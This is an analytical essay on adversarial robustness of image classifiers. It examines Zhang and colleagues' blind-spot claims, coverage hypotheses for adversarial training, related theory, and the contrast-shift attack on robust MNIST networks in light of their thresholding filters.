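With equal budgets, attacks succeed about three times as often on Fashion-MNIST as on MNIST. This reverses the order that the divergence appeared to explain and agrees with the average normalized distance. The reversal suggests that Fashion-MNIST's rank as the best-defended dataset depends on its small budget. It doesn't refute the link with divergence, because the networks are different and their own embeddings might give other divergences. Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the table that the effectiveness of adversarial training doesn't depend on accuracy, but this conclusion seems to depend on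 the small budget too. In both equal-budget comparisons, attacks succeed more often on the dataset with the lower clean accuracy.

### What the divergence measures

The K-L divergence isn't symmetric, and the direction used here is poorly suited to finding blind spots. Suppose a region of the map holds 10% of a class's test images but only 1% of its training images. The rest of the map then holds 90% and 99%. The published direction weights each region by its share of training images, which gives

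0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071

The poorly covered region contributes the negative term. The opposite direction weights each region by its share of test images and gives

0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144

In the opposite measure, the poorly covered region contributes the large positive term. If that region's share of the training images fell from 1% to 0.1%, the opposite measure would rise from 0.144 to 0.367, while the published measure would rise only from 0.071 to 0.100.

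The divergence also has no clear reason to be far from zero. Makers of such datasets usually split one pool of images at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets have the same underlying distribution. An estimate above zero then reflects the limited number of images and the method of calculation. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, not to preserve densities, and Scott's rule gives the smaller test set wider kernels.

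The embedding may contribute even more. On CIFAR-10 the estimate is 0.571 with the adversarially trained embedding and 0.143 with the ordinary one, a fourfold difference for the same images. One likely reason is that the network computing the embedding was trained on the training images and not the test images. A network that fits its training images completely even under attack, like the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues, may group the training images of a class tightly and scatter the test images more widely. The high divergence would then be another symptom of the robust generalization gap and couldn't explain it. Zhang and colleagues call the estimate a rough characterization and acknowledge that the true divergence can't be obtained.

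Other attempts to explain robustness with one number per dataset have had similar problems. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which avoids comparing digits with photographs. It measured the distance between images of different classes in ℓ2, because the ℓ∞ distance between almost any two images is close to 1. Turning MNIST into pure black and white increased this distance considerably, and raising the saturation of CIFAR-10 increased it steadily. But the distance didn't fully explain how robustness varied among the versions.

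### Repetitions by others

No one appears to have published the same binned curves for the robust models of 2025 and 2026, although a less prominent source may include them. Zhang and colleagues presented their results at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2019, so their curves describe networks available by then. The leading CIFAR-10 models have since become much more robust. A newer model could have a lower curve with the same slope, or one that has dropped mainly at large distances from the training data, and the 2019 plots don't show which is more likely.

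*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on how the properties of training data affect robustness. It reports that adversarial examples are common in regions with few data points, and that robust accuracy tends to be higher when the images within each class lie close together. Both findings are consistent with the trend in the binned curves, although density within a class differs somewhat from D, which ignores labels.

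Xiong and colleagues also found that most of the papers examine one property of the data at a time, although the properties are hard to change separately. For instance, reducing the number of dimensions also removes features that help tell the classes apart. The binned curves have the same limitation because they plot attack success against distance alone.

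## Why robustness might weaken away from the training data

Zhang and colleagues attribute their curves to a limit of adversarial training. The attack used in training perturbs only training images, so even solving the training problem perfectly would guarantee robustness only around those images. They say the procedure doesn't "cover" a test image from a region with few training images. They argue that MNIST and Fashion-MNIST vary in few enough ways for the training set to cover most of the data, while CIFAR-10 and ImageNet vary in too many. They don't specify how close a training image has to be to cover a test image, or whether one is enough.

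### Three versions of the coverage hypothesis

The ε-ball of a training image is the set of all images within ε of it. Adversarial training draws its perturbed images from these balls, and the coverage hypothesis can refer to any of three claims about what happens outside them.

- In the literal version, a test image is safe if it lies inside the ε-ball of some training image, and has no protection otherwise.
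- In the local version, robustness extends some way beyond the balls and fades with distance.
- In the density version, one close training image isn't enough, and robustness requires many similar training images in the same region.

A test image inside the ball around a training image can still be vulnerable, because an attack can push it out of the ball. Suppose a network correctly classifies everything within a distance R of a training image, and a test image of the same class lies at a distance s from it. By the triangle inequality, attacks on the test image are guaranteed to fail only up to a budget of R − s. If R is 0.3, the training budget on MNIST, and s is 0.1, the guarantee covers attacks up to 0.2. It would cover the full budget only if the test image were an exact copy of the training image (s = 0).

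### How far apart the images are in pixels

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

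| Dataset | ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Test-to-training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 7.1 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 44.8 |

The binned curves for MNIST use ε = 0.3, which reduces the ratio in the first row to 2.7. That is still enough to keep the classes apart, because two ε-balls overlap only if their centres are within 2ε of each other, or 0.6 here. Adversarial training therefore never leads the network to learn a wrong class for any point an attacker could reach from an MNIST test image, and the same is true of CIFAR-10.

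The literal version depends on a different distance, from a test image to the nearest training image of its own class. This distance could be smaller, but on MNIST it is unlikely to be small enough. The ℓ∞ distance is the difference at the most different pixel, and MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so one pixel that is ink in one image and background in the other puts the two nearly 1 apart. A training image within 0.3 of a test image would need ink in all the same places. On CIFAR-10, a training image would have to match all 3,072 values of the test image to within about 3% of their range.

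Yet the MNIST network withstands the attack on about 90% of the test images that it classifies correctly. The ε-balls probably contain almost none of the test images, because an image would have to be a near-copy of a training image to fall inside one. The literal version therefore fails, and the robustness on MNIST must come from something else.

Rounding is a likely factor. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a model in which every pixel is either +1 or −1 and each class has a fixed pattern. Each pixel of an image matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least of the order of d^(−1/4), where d is the number of pixels, a classifier built from a single example has an error rate of at most 1%. Rounding each pixel to +1 or −1 before classification keeps the error at or below 1% under any ℓ∞ attack with ε below 1, because the attack cannot push any pixel across zero.

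On MNIST, an attack with ε = 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel past the midpoint of 0.5, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes the attack's changes however far the image is from the training data. Rounding fails only at pixels that were already grey. For example, an attacker can move a pixel from 0.4 to 0.7, which makes it round to 1 instead of 0.

### How robustness could extend beyond the balls

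Rounding can't explain the partial robustness on CIFAR-10, where pixel values fill the whole range. A more general mechanism is smoothness. A network produces one score per class, and its scores are L-locally Lipschitz around an image if none of them changes by more than L times the distance moved:

|f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Suppose the correct class's score leads every other class's by at least g, and moving the image a distance t changes each score by at most L·t. The lead then shrinks by at most 2L·t, so the attacker has to move the image at least g/(2L) to change the prediction. If a network has learned scores that change slowly around its training images, they might also change slowly around new ones.

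Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by searching, within the budget around each test image, for the point where the scores changed fastest relative to the distance moved. The highest rate found averaged 425.7 for an ordinarily trained network and 26.2 for an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 0% and 43.5%, respectively. The smoothing therefore reaches test images that almost certainly lie outside every ball, as the local version requires.

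How far robustness extends beyond the training images depends on more than the images themselves. In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the prediction under perturbations within the budget. In one setting, robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set rose from 48.6% to 52.3% with the same training images. The robust generalization gap shrank from 42.7 to 26.5 points, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 91.2% to 78.8%.

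The simplest exact model of the local version is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image. Let a be the ℓ2 distance from a test image to the nearest training image of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest one of any other class. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove that a correctly classified image is safe from any perturbation smaller than

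(b − a) / 2

A perturbation of size t can increase a by at most t and decrease b by at most t, so which neighbour is closer can't change until t reaches (b − a)/2. For a training image, a is zero, so the safe distance is b/2. As the training set grows without limit, a shrinks to zero for test images too, so they become as safe as training images if the classes are separate.

The same formula shows why it matters that D ignores labels. With a = 4 and b = 10, the image is safe up to 3. With a = 4 and b = 5, it is safe only up to 0.5, although its nearest training image is just as close. An image with a = 10 and b = 20 is farther from the training data than either, yet safe up to 5. Even in a model where closeness to the training data protects an image, the distance to the nearest training image isn't enough to predict whether an attack succeeds.

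Adversarially trained networks can be vulnerable even at their training images. Hagai and Weiss took a RobustBench model trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations of length about 1.74, the greatest ℓ2 length that those ℓ∞ perturbations can have. Accuracy fell below 5%, and the adversarial examples they show come from training images. The network's robustness seems to generalize better to new images than to new kinds of perturbation.

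### Covering the images and covering their surroundings

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a geometric reason why covering is hard. They assume that valid images form a surface M of dimension k inside the d-dimensional space of all pixel values. Here k is the number of independent ways in which an image can vary and still be valid, and it is usually far smaller than d. A robust classifier has to be correct on the whole tube of points within ε of the surface. Adversarial training sees only the balls around the training points. With |X| training points and ℓ2 balls, the share of the tube that the balls fill is at most

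π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · |X| · εᵏ / vol(M)

where vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the surface and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. As d grows with k fixed, this share goes to zero.

Their test case has two classes, each a flat 20 by 20 square, placed 2 apart. The 450 training points form a grid dense enough that every point on the squares is within 1 of a training point. With k = 2, ε = 1 and a total area of 800, the formula reduces to 3.53/d. The balls cover the squares completely, but they fill at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions, 3.5% in 100 and 0.7% in 500.

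A test point on a square can lie in the middle of a grid cell, exactly 1 from the nearest training points. If an attacker moves it a distance h at right angles to the square, its distance to those training points becomes √(1 + h²), which is more than 1, so the point is outside every ball of radius 1 around a training point. Extra dimensions add more directions at right angles to the square.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then trained networks on the squares with PGD at ε = 1 and attacked them at the middles of the cells. They found adversarial examples with perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbation needed shrank as they added dimensions. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on the same data. Denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points, which brought every test point within 0.5 and 0.25 of the training data respectively, made the networks more robust, especially when there were few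 extra dimensions. The networks still didn't match the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

This experiment directly reduced the distance to the training data and robustness improved, which is better evidence for the coverage hypothesis than a correlation would be. However, it can't distinguish the local version of the hypothesis from the density version. Each halving of the distance roughly quadrupled the number of training points, so the test points gained both a closer neighbour and more neighbours.

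The two kinds of classifier also differ in how many training points they need. Let δ be the largest distance from any point on the squares to the nearest training point. A nearest-neighbour classifier is correct on the whole tube if δ is at most 2√(1 − ε). A method that guarantees correctness only inside balls of radius 1 needs δ to be at most √(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.6, these limits are 1.26 and 0.8. For flat surfaces of dimension k, the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many points, a factor of 2 for k = 2 and 1,024 for k = 20.

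These theorems limit what adversarial training can guarantee, but they don't determine how robust a network will be. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) develops the argument further and states explicitly that adversarial examples will still exist, and probably be easy to find, if the method behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. The smoothness measured on CIFAR-10 test images shows that real networks don't behave arbitrarily there.

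### How many training images robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem about the amount of data uses a model in which an image has d coordinates and belongs to class +1 or −1. Each image is its class's pattern, θ for one class and −θ for the other, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The pattern has length √d, so a typical coordinate of it is about 1 in size. σ can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

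One training image is enough for an ordinary error rate of 1%. Multiplying the image by its label gives a list of weights w, and the classifier labels a new image by the sign of its correlation with w. Each weight is unreliable, but the errors largely cancel over many coordinates.

An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation by pushing every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, including weights that are mostly noise. If w is the average of n labelled images, the noise in each weight is about σ/√n, and the attack shifts the total by about ε · d · σ/√n. The correct signal is about d. Leaving out constants, the classifier withstands the attack if

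n > ε²σ², which is ε²√d when σ = d^(1/4)

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number is sufficient for perturbations up to a constant size, and that no learning method can succeed with far fewer examples. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, any method has a robust error of nearly 50%, which is close to random guessing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, but this can't be used as an estimate for real photographs because the constants are unspecified and the model is too simple.

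This result describes a different kind of failure from the coverage hypothesis, though the two are often cited together. In the proof, a single perturbation per class is enough to fool the classifier on a constant share of new images, wherever they lie. Distances between images of the same class also barely vary in the theorem's data model. The squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, so for d = 3,072 the distance varies by only about 1.3% of its average, and a binned curve would cover almost no range of distances. The theorem can therefore account for a large robust generalization gap without any blind spots. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise stresses the amount of training data, and concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize.

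The density version has a closer counterpart in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018), which studies a classifier that takes a majority vote among the k nearest training images, with two classes and ℓ2 distances. Some images are ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. If k stays fixed, the safe distance around such an image shrinks to zero as the training set grows, because the set eventually includes images of both classes arbitrarily close to it. More data then makes the classifier less robust around such images, even if its accuracy remains high.

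A vote among many neighbours avoids this problem. If k is at least of the order of √(d · n · log n), the classifier's robustness approaches that of the best classifier for unperturbed images as the training set grows. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, this is about 41,000, or most of the training set. Wang and colleagues consider a k this large impractical, so they instead remove training images until those with different labels are far enough apart.

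Whether one neighbour is enough thus depends on whether the classes overlap. Hagai and Weiss argue that the classes don't overlap at the usual budgets, since experimenters choose ε so that no perturbation changes the true class. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured support this argument. If the classes are separate, no images are ambiguous, which weakens the case for needing many neighbours, at least for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

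Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derive how fast the best possible classifier improves with more data. They measure its excess risk, which is its error rate under attack minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach without an attack. In the worst case over a broad class of distributions, and up to constant factors, the excess risk with n training examples and an ℓ2 budget of r is

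n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

where β describes how smoothly the probability of each class varies across the space, and α how rarely examples fall where the two classes are almost equally likely. The formula holds when β is the same in every direction and αβ is below 1.

Only the first term depends on the amount of data. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, halving that term takes 4 times as many examples in one dimension and 256 times as many in ten. The second term remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. It comes from classes that meet at a boundary, so it may not apply to image classes as well separated as those in the table.

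The classifier that reaches this rate fits its predictions over regions at least on the order of r^(1/(β+1)) wide. For β = 1 and an attack radius of r = 0.01, that width is about 0.1, ten times the radius. The classifier therefore uses data from a neighbourhood much wider than the attack, which is consistent with the density version, in which a single close example isn't enough.

But the theorem assumes that the data fill the whole space, with a density that never falls below a fixed minimum. This excludes the sparsely populated regions where blind spots could occur. The rates also average the risk over the distribution, so they don't show how risk changes with distance from the training data.

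### When a small error rate is enough

Gilmer and co-authors proposed a model in which adversarial examples don't depend on distance to the training data. In it, a network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. According to Schmidt and colleagues' summary, even a small error rate on ordinary inputs becomes a large one under attack.

The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains why a small error rate can leave most points close to a mistake. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the sphere, all in a cap around one pole. The cap starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.104. Half of all points are above the equator, so they are within about 0.104 of a mistake, and about 99% of points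 are within 0.21. By comparison, two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, half of all points would be more than 1.27 from a cap covering the same 1% of the surface. The isoperimetric inequality shows that, for a given error rate, no arrangement of the mistakes leaves more points beyond a given distance from them than a cap. The network can therefore become more robust only by making fewer mistakes, and cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the median distance only from 0.104 to 0.138.

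Schmidt and colleagues have two objections. In their own models, a few training examples reduce the ordinary error almost to zero and attacks still succeed, so a small error rate can't be the only cause. Also, the spheres differ only in radius, so they suspect that the difficulty comes from the type of network rather than a lack of information in the data.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell add that the spheres experiment used too few training points to cover the spheres. They trained a network to distinguish two densely sampled circles and found adversarial examples even when it classified every point on the circles correctly. In the plane, 88% of the perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% expected for random directions. These adversarial examples lie off the circles, whereas Gilmer and co-authors found theirs on the spheres.

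Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks show that ordinary error doesn't determine robustness in practice either. The adversarially trained network misclassified more unaltered test images than the ordinarily trained one (16.5% versus 6.2%), but its robust accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. The sphere geometry sets only an upper limit on robustness, so these results don't contradict it, but the ordinary network must be far below any such limit.

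### What each account predicts for the curve

The accounts make different predictions about the attack success rate for images at D = 0, the slope of the curve, and how the curve changes with more training images.

| Account | Attack success at D = 0 | Slope | Effect of more training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal coverage | As low as on training images | A sudden jump just outside the balls, then flat | Helps only test images that gain a near-copy |
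| Local coverage | Low | Gradual rise | Moves test images to the left along the same curve |
| Density | Low only where many training images are close | Gradual rise, clearest when D averages over many neighbours | Helps where many similar images arrive, but a single near-copy does little |
| Two Gaussians | Same as elsewhere | Flat | Lowers the whole curve |
| Concentric spheres | Same as elsewhere, and dependent on the ordinary error rate | Flat, unless the mistakes cluster far from the training data | Lowers the curve only as far as ordinary errors become rarer |

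The gradual rise that Zhang and colleagues report fits the local and density versions best. The two flat accounts could still be partly right, because a shortage of data could raise the whole curve while something else makes it slope upward. An attack success rate well above zero even close to the training data would suggest such a mixture.

The curve's height at D = 0 is difficult to read from the published plots. On CIFAR-10 with the adversarially trained embedding, the marks on the distance axis start at 1.0, so a reader would have to guess how the curve continues to zero. D also measures distance between embeddings, while the balls, tubes and safe distances in the theorems are in pixel space. Two images can have the same embedding and still differ by far more than ε in their pixels, so even an image at D = 0 may lie outside every ball.

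## Attacks on rescaled and shifted images

A binned curve compares different test images, and the ones far from the training data may differ from the rest in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues also slightly altered the contrast and brightness of each test image, checked that the network still classified the images correctly, and then attacked them. On MNIST, the attack success rate rose from under 10% to almost 100%.

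Zhang and colleagues call this a blind-spot attack. They define a blind-spot image as one that people recognize easily and the network classifies correctly, but that lies far from every training image, so that an ordinary attack needs only a small perturbation to succeed. Song and co-authors had already defeated adversarially trained networks with images from a generative network, and Zhang and colleagues interpret those images as blind spots. Their own method uses only a simple formula to produce such images.

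### How the attack works

The formula changes every pixel of a test image x in the same way:

x′ = αx + β

Pixel values run from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white). An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a β above 0 brightens the whole image. MNIST digits are white on a black background. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, black pixels move to −0.35 and white pixels to 0.35, so the digit becomes slightly darker and its background lighter. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, black pixels move to −0.2 and white pixels stay at 0.5, which gives a white digit on a dark grey background.

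The network still classifies the new image x′ correctly, so x′ is not an adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a new natural image, run the Carlini-Wagner attack on it, and measure the perturbation from x′ rather than from x.

They count successes under two criteria. The first allows perturbations of up to ε, as before. The second allows only αε, because the transformation has also scaled the image by α. The MNIST results for ε = 0.3 are as follows.

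| α | β | Accuracy without attack | Attack success within ε | Attack success within αε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The mildest transformation, α = 0.9 with β = 0, changes each pixel by at most 0.05 but raises attack success from 9.70% to 75.20%. In the last row, the network still classifies 98.1% of the images correctly, but the attack succeeds on nearly all of them.

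Suppose a network adjusted for contrast by first computing (x′ − β)/α. This would turn x′ back into x, and a perturbation δ into δ/α. The stricter criterion limits δ to αε, so δ/α would be at most ε, and the attack would succeed exactly as often as on the unchanged images, 9.70% of the time. The measured rates are up to ten times as high, so the tested network must depend on absolute pixel values.

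Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST and with the two other defences, Wong and Kolter's and Sinha and co-authors'. Each cell below gives the attack success rate within the full budget, then within α times the budget. The budget is 0.1 in ℓ∞ for the first three networks and 2 in ℓ2 for the networks that use Sinha and co-authors' defence.

| α | β | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST, Wong and Kolter | MNIST, Sinha and co-authors | Fashion-MNIST, Sinha and co-authors |
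|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 6.40% | 2.15% | 6.85% | 12.2% | 31.4% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 11.25% / 9.05% | 5.55% / 4.35% | 15.45% / 9.3% | 27.05% / 22.95% | 46.3% / 41.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 22.55% / 18.55% | 28.5% / 17.55% | 39.75% / 29.35% | 36.15% / 30.9% | 58% / 53.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 25.70% / 19.15% | 30.1% / 15.4% | 34.25% / 24.65% | 45.25% / 31.55% | 61.2% / 51.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 62.60% / 55.95% | 86.35% / 80.7% | 69.95% / 65.2% | 58.9% / 45.6% | 69.1% / 62.85% |

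Accuracy without an attack changes by at most 0.7 percentage points in these tests. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, which was trained without PGD, is the most robust of the five on unchanged images but loses the most robustness here, so the effect is not specific to adversarial training with PGD.

### Distances that hardly change

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the transformations move test images into blind spots. If so, the transformed images should lie farther from the training data than the originals. They plotted histograms of D for the original and transformed images, with α = 0.7 for MNIST, α = 0.9 for Fashion-MNIST and β = 0 for both. The histograms differed too little for them to detect the change reliably.

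In the embedding they measured, these images are about as close to the training data as ordinary test images. They present this as a problem for defenders, who can't use distance to recognize a blind-spot attack, but it is also a problem for their explanation.

If attack success depended only on D, a new set of images with nearly the same distances would have nearly the same overall success rate, about 9.7%. For the MNIST images in the histogram, the rate is 98.6%. Even if every failed attack were on the tenth of the images closest to the training data, the rate there would be 86%. Closeness in the embedding no longer gives these images much protection, so D does not capture whatever made them vulnerable.

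### Measuring from the original image

A simpler possibility is that the transformation moves the image towards the edge of the region in which the network is robust, and the attack then moves it past that edge. Zhang and colleagues don't test this, but their tables contain enough data for a rough check.

The formula changes a pixel of value v by (α − 1)v + β. When β is zero or positive, black pixels (v = −0.5) move the most, by

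s = (1 − α)/2 + β

So x′ lies within s of x in the ℓ∞ norm. If the attack then finds an adversarial example z within ε of x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ‖z − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε + s

The ball of radius s + ε around the original image x therefore contains the ball of radius ε around the new image x′, so an attack on x with budget s + ε can reach every point that an attack on x′ with budget ε can reach. Under the stricter criterion, the sum is s + αε.

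Sorting the thirteen MNIST rates by this sum gives the following order.

| Farthest reach from the original image | α | β | Budget around x′ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.32 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 15.20% |
| 0.34 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 52.30% |
| 0.35 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 75.20% |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 82.45% |
| 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 82.50% |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 93.65% |
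| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 94.85% |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 95.45% |
| 0.45 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 98.60% |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 99.55% |
| 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 99.95% |
| 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 99.95% |

The success rate never falls as the reach increases. This is partly because a larger budget can't lower the success rate on the same images. But the sum of shift and budget also orders different transformations correctly, which the size of the shift alone doesn't do. The images with α = 0.8 and β = 0 have shifted by 0.10, twice as far as those with α = 0.9 and β = 0. The attack succeeds on 52.30% of them within a budget of 0.24, compared with 75.20% of the less altered images within a budget of 0.30.

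The same order holds for both of Wong and Kolter's networks. On MNIST, attack success rises from 2.15% at a reach of 0.10 to 15.4% at 0.14, about 29% at 0.15 and 86.35% at 0.20. The adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network has one small exception, a drop from 19.15% at 0.14 to 18.55% at 0.145. If Zhang and colleagues attacked 2,000 images in each condition, the difference is twelve images.

The sum also explains why accuracy holds. No transformation in the MNIST table changes a pixel by more than 0.3, the training budget, so x′ is one of the perturbed versions of x that the network was trained to withstand. If no attack within 0.3 can succeed on an image, the network must also classify the transformed image correctly. The same is true of the other ℓ∞ networks, for which the largest change and the budget are both 0.1. Steady accuracy is therefore expected from a robust network and doesn't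 show that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

### The missing control

The experiment compares attacks on transformed and unchanged images, both with budget ε. It has no control that attacks the unchanged images with budget s + ε. Such a control would show how much of the rise in attack success rate comes from the larger total perturbation alone.

A shift of at most s can also reduce an image's safe distance by at most s. For example, if the smallest perturbation that fools the network on x is 0.33, then x′ has a safe distance of at least 0.28 when α = 0.9 and β = 0. A loss of 0.05 is enough to turn a failed attack into a success, because the threshold for a successful attack is 0.30.

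With those settings, the attack finds adversarial examples for 75.20% of the transformed images, all within 0.35 of the originals. On the unchanged images, it finds adversarial examples within 0.30 for only 9.70%. So about two-thirds of the images have an adversarial example within 0.35 of the original, although the attack found none within 0.30. The network's robustness on ordinary MNIST images must therefore end abruptly just beyond the perturbation limit used in training.

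Direct attacks on images with unchanged contrast and brightness support this. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with PGD at various budgets and noted that accuracy dropped sharply shortly after 0.3. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, report that the robust accuracy of the Mądry group's pre-trained robust network fell from 89.72% at 0.3 to 34.88% at 0.35. Clean accuracy was 98.04%, so attack success rose from 8.5% to 64.4%. The blind-spot attack with the same reach of 0.35 had a success rate of 75.20%.

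*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) attacked a network released by the same group with many methods and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The median perturbation size was 0.34, counting images the network misclassified without any perturbation as size zero. Given the network's clean accuracy of 98.8%, attack success at 0.34 is about 49%. In the blind-spot experiment, attack success at the same perturbation size is 52.30%.

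A perfect attack on the same network and images would have to succeed on unchanged images at least about as often as on transformed ones. The measured rates on unchanged images are somewhat lower, but none of the attacks is perfect. Eykholt and colleagues used a form of PGD, which according to Zhang and colleagues generally finds larger perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack. The clean accuracies also differ a little from the 98.2% that Zhang and colleagues report, so the three groups may not have tested the same network. These figures approximate the missing control but can't replace it.

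The control would take little work, because Zhang and colleagues could reuse the smallest perturbations they already found for the unchanged images and count how many are below 0.35, 0.40 and so on. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes another attack that gives the robust accuracy at every budget from a single run.

### Thresholding filters in the MNIST network

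The reason for the abrupt end at 0.3 is visible in the network's weights. In an appendix to their paper, Mądry and colleagues inspected two robust MNIST networks that differ only in their random starting weights. One of them is the "secret" network that Zhang and colleagues later attacked. The first layer has 32 filters, each of which normally combines the values of neighbouring pixels. In the robust networks, only three filters are in use, and each has a single weight that isn't zero. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

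ReLU(a·v − b)

where v is the pixel value and a and b are constants. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is zero until v exceeds b/a. Mądry and colleagues call this a thresholding filter. The first layer produces three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

From here on, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose a filter has a threshold of 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, so the filter still outputs zero and the attack on that pixel doesn't affect the rest of the network.

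After the transformation with α = 0.9 and β = 0, the same pixel starts at 0.05. The attacker can raise it to 0.35, and the filter passes on a value proportional to the extra 0.05. This value is small, but Eykholt and colleagues found that about 82% of MNIST pixels, or some 640 of the 784 in an image, are close to black. The attacker can therefore send a signal through hundreds of pixels that the filter blocked before. If the background starts at 0.3, as it does with α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, almost any increase gets through.

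A comparison in Zhang and colleagues' table fits this account. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the background brightens by 0.1 and the white ink stays the same, and 93.65% of attacks succeed. With α = 0.8 and β = 0, the background brightens by 0.1 and the ink also darkens by 0.1, and 94.85% succeed. Changing the ink as well makes almost no difference, so the shift in the background seems to cause most of the vulnerability.

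Thresholds could also explain why the histograms of D hardly move. In the MNIST images used for the histogram, the background has a value of 0.15, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the filter gives the same output for it as for pure black. If the robust network also computed the embeddings, it would remove most of the change in the background before the embedding layer. D would then be insensitive to the change that makes the images easier to attack.

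Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, had used the filters to design an attack on the same secret network a year earlier. They added the same constant to every pixel, without using gradients, and found the network more sensitive to this offset than an undefended network. They argue that the filters are a good strategy against PGD because the filters and the learned constants together cancel perturbations up to the training budget. They also object that a network with 29 of its 32 filters idle uses little of its capacity.

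### How much the filters explain

Thresholding filters appear in other networks too. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports them in a separately trained MNIST network that resists ℓ∞ attacks. The layer with which Schmidt and colleagues reduced the number of training images that MNIST requires also consists of two such filters, with fixed thresholds:

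ReLU(v − ε) and ReLU(v − (1 − ε))

A black pixel raised by up to ε gives zero in both channels. When a white pixel is lowered by up to ε, both outputs can change, but the first minus the second is always 1 − 2ε. A later layer that subtracts the second channel from the first therefore removes the effect of any permitted change to a black or white pixel.

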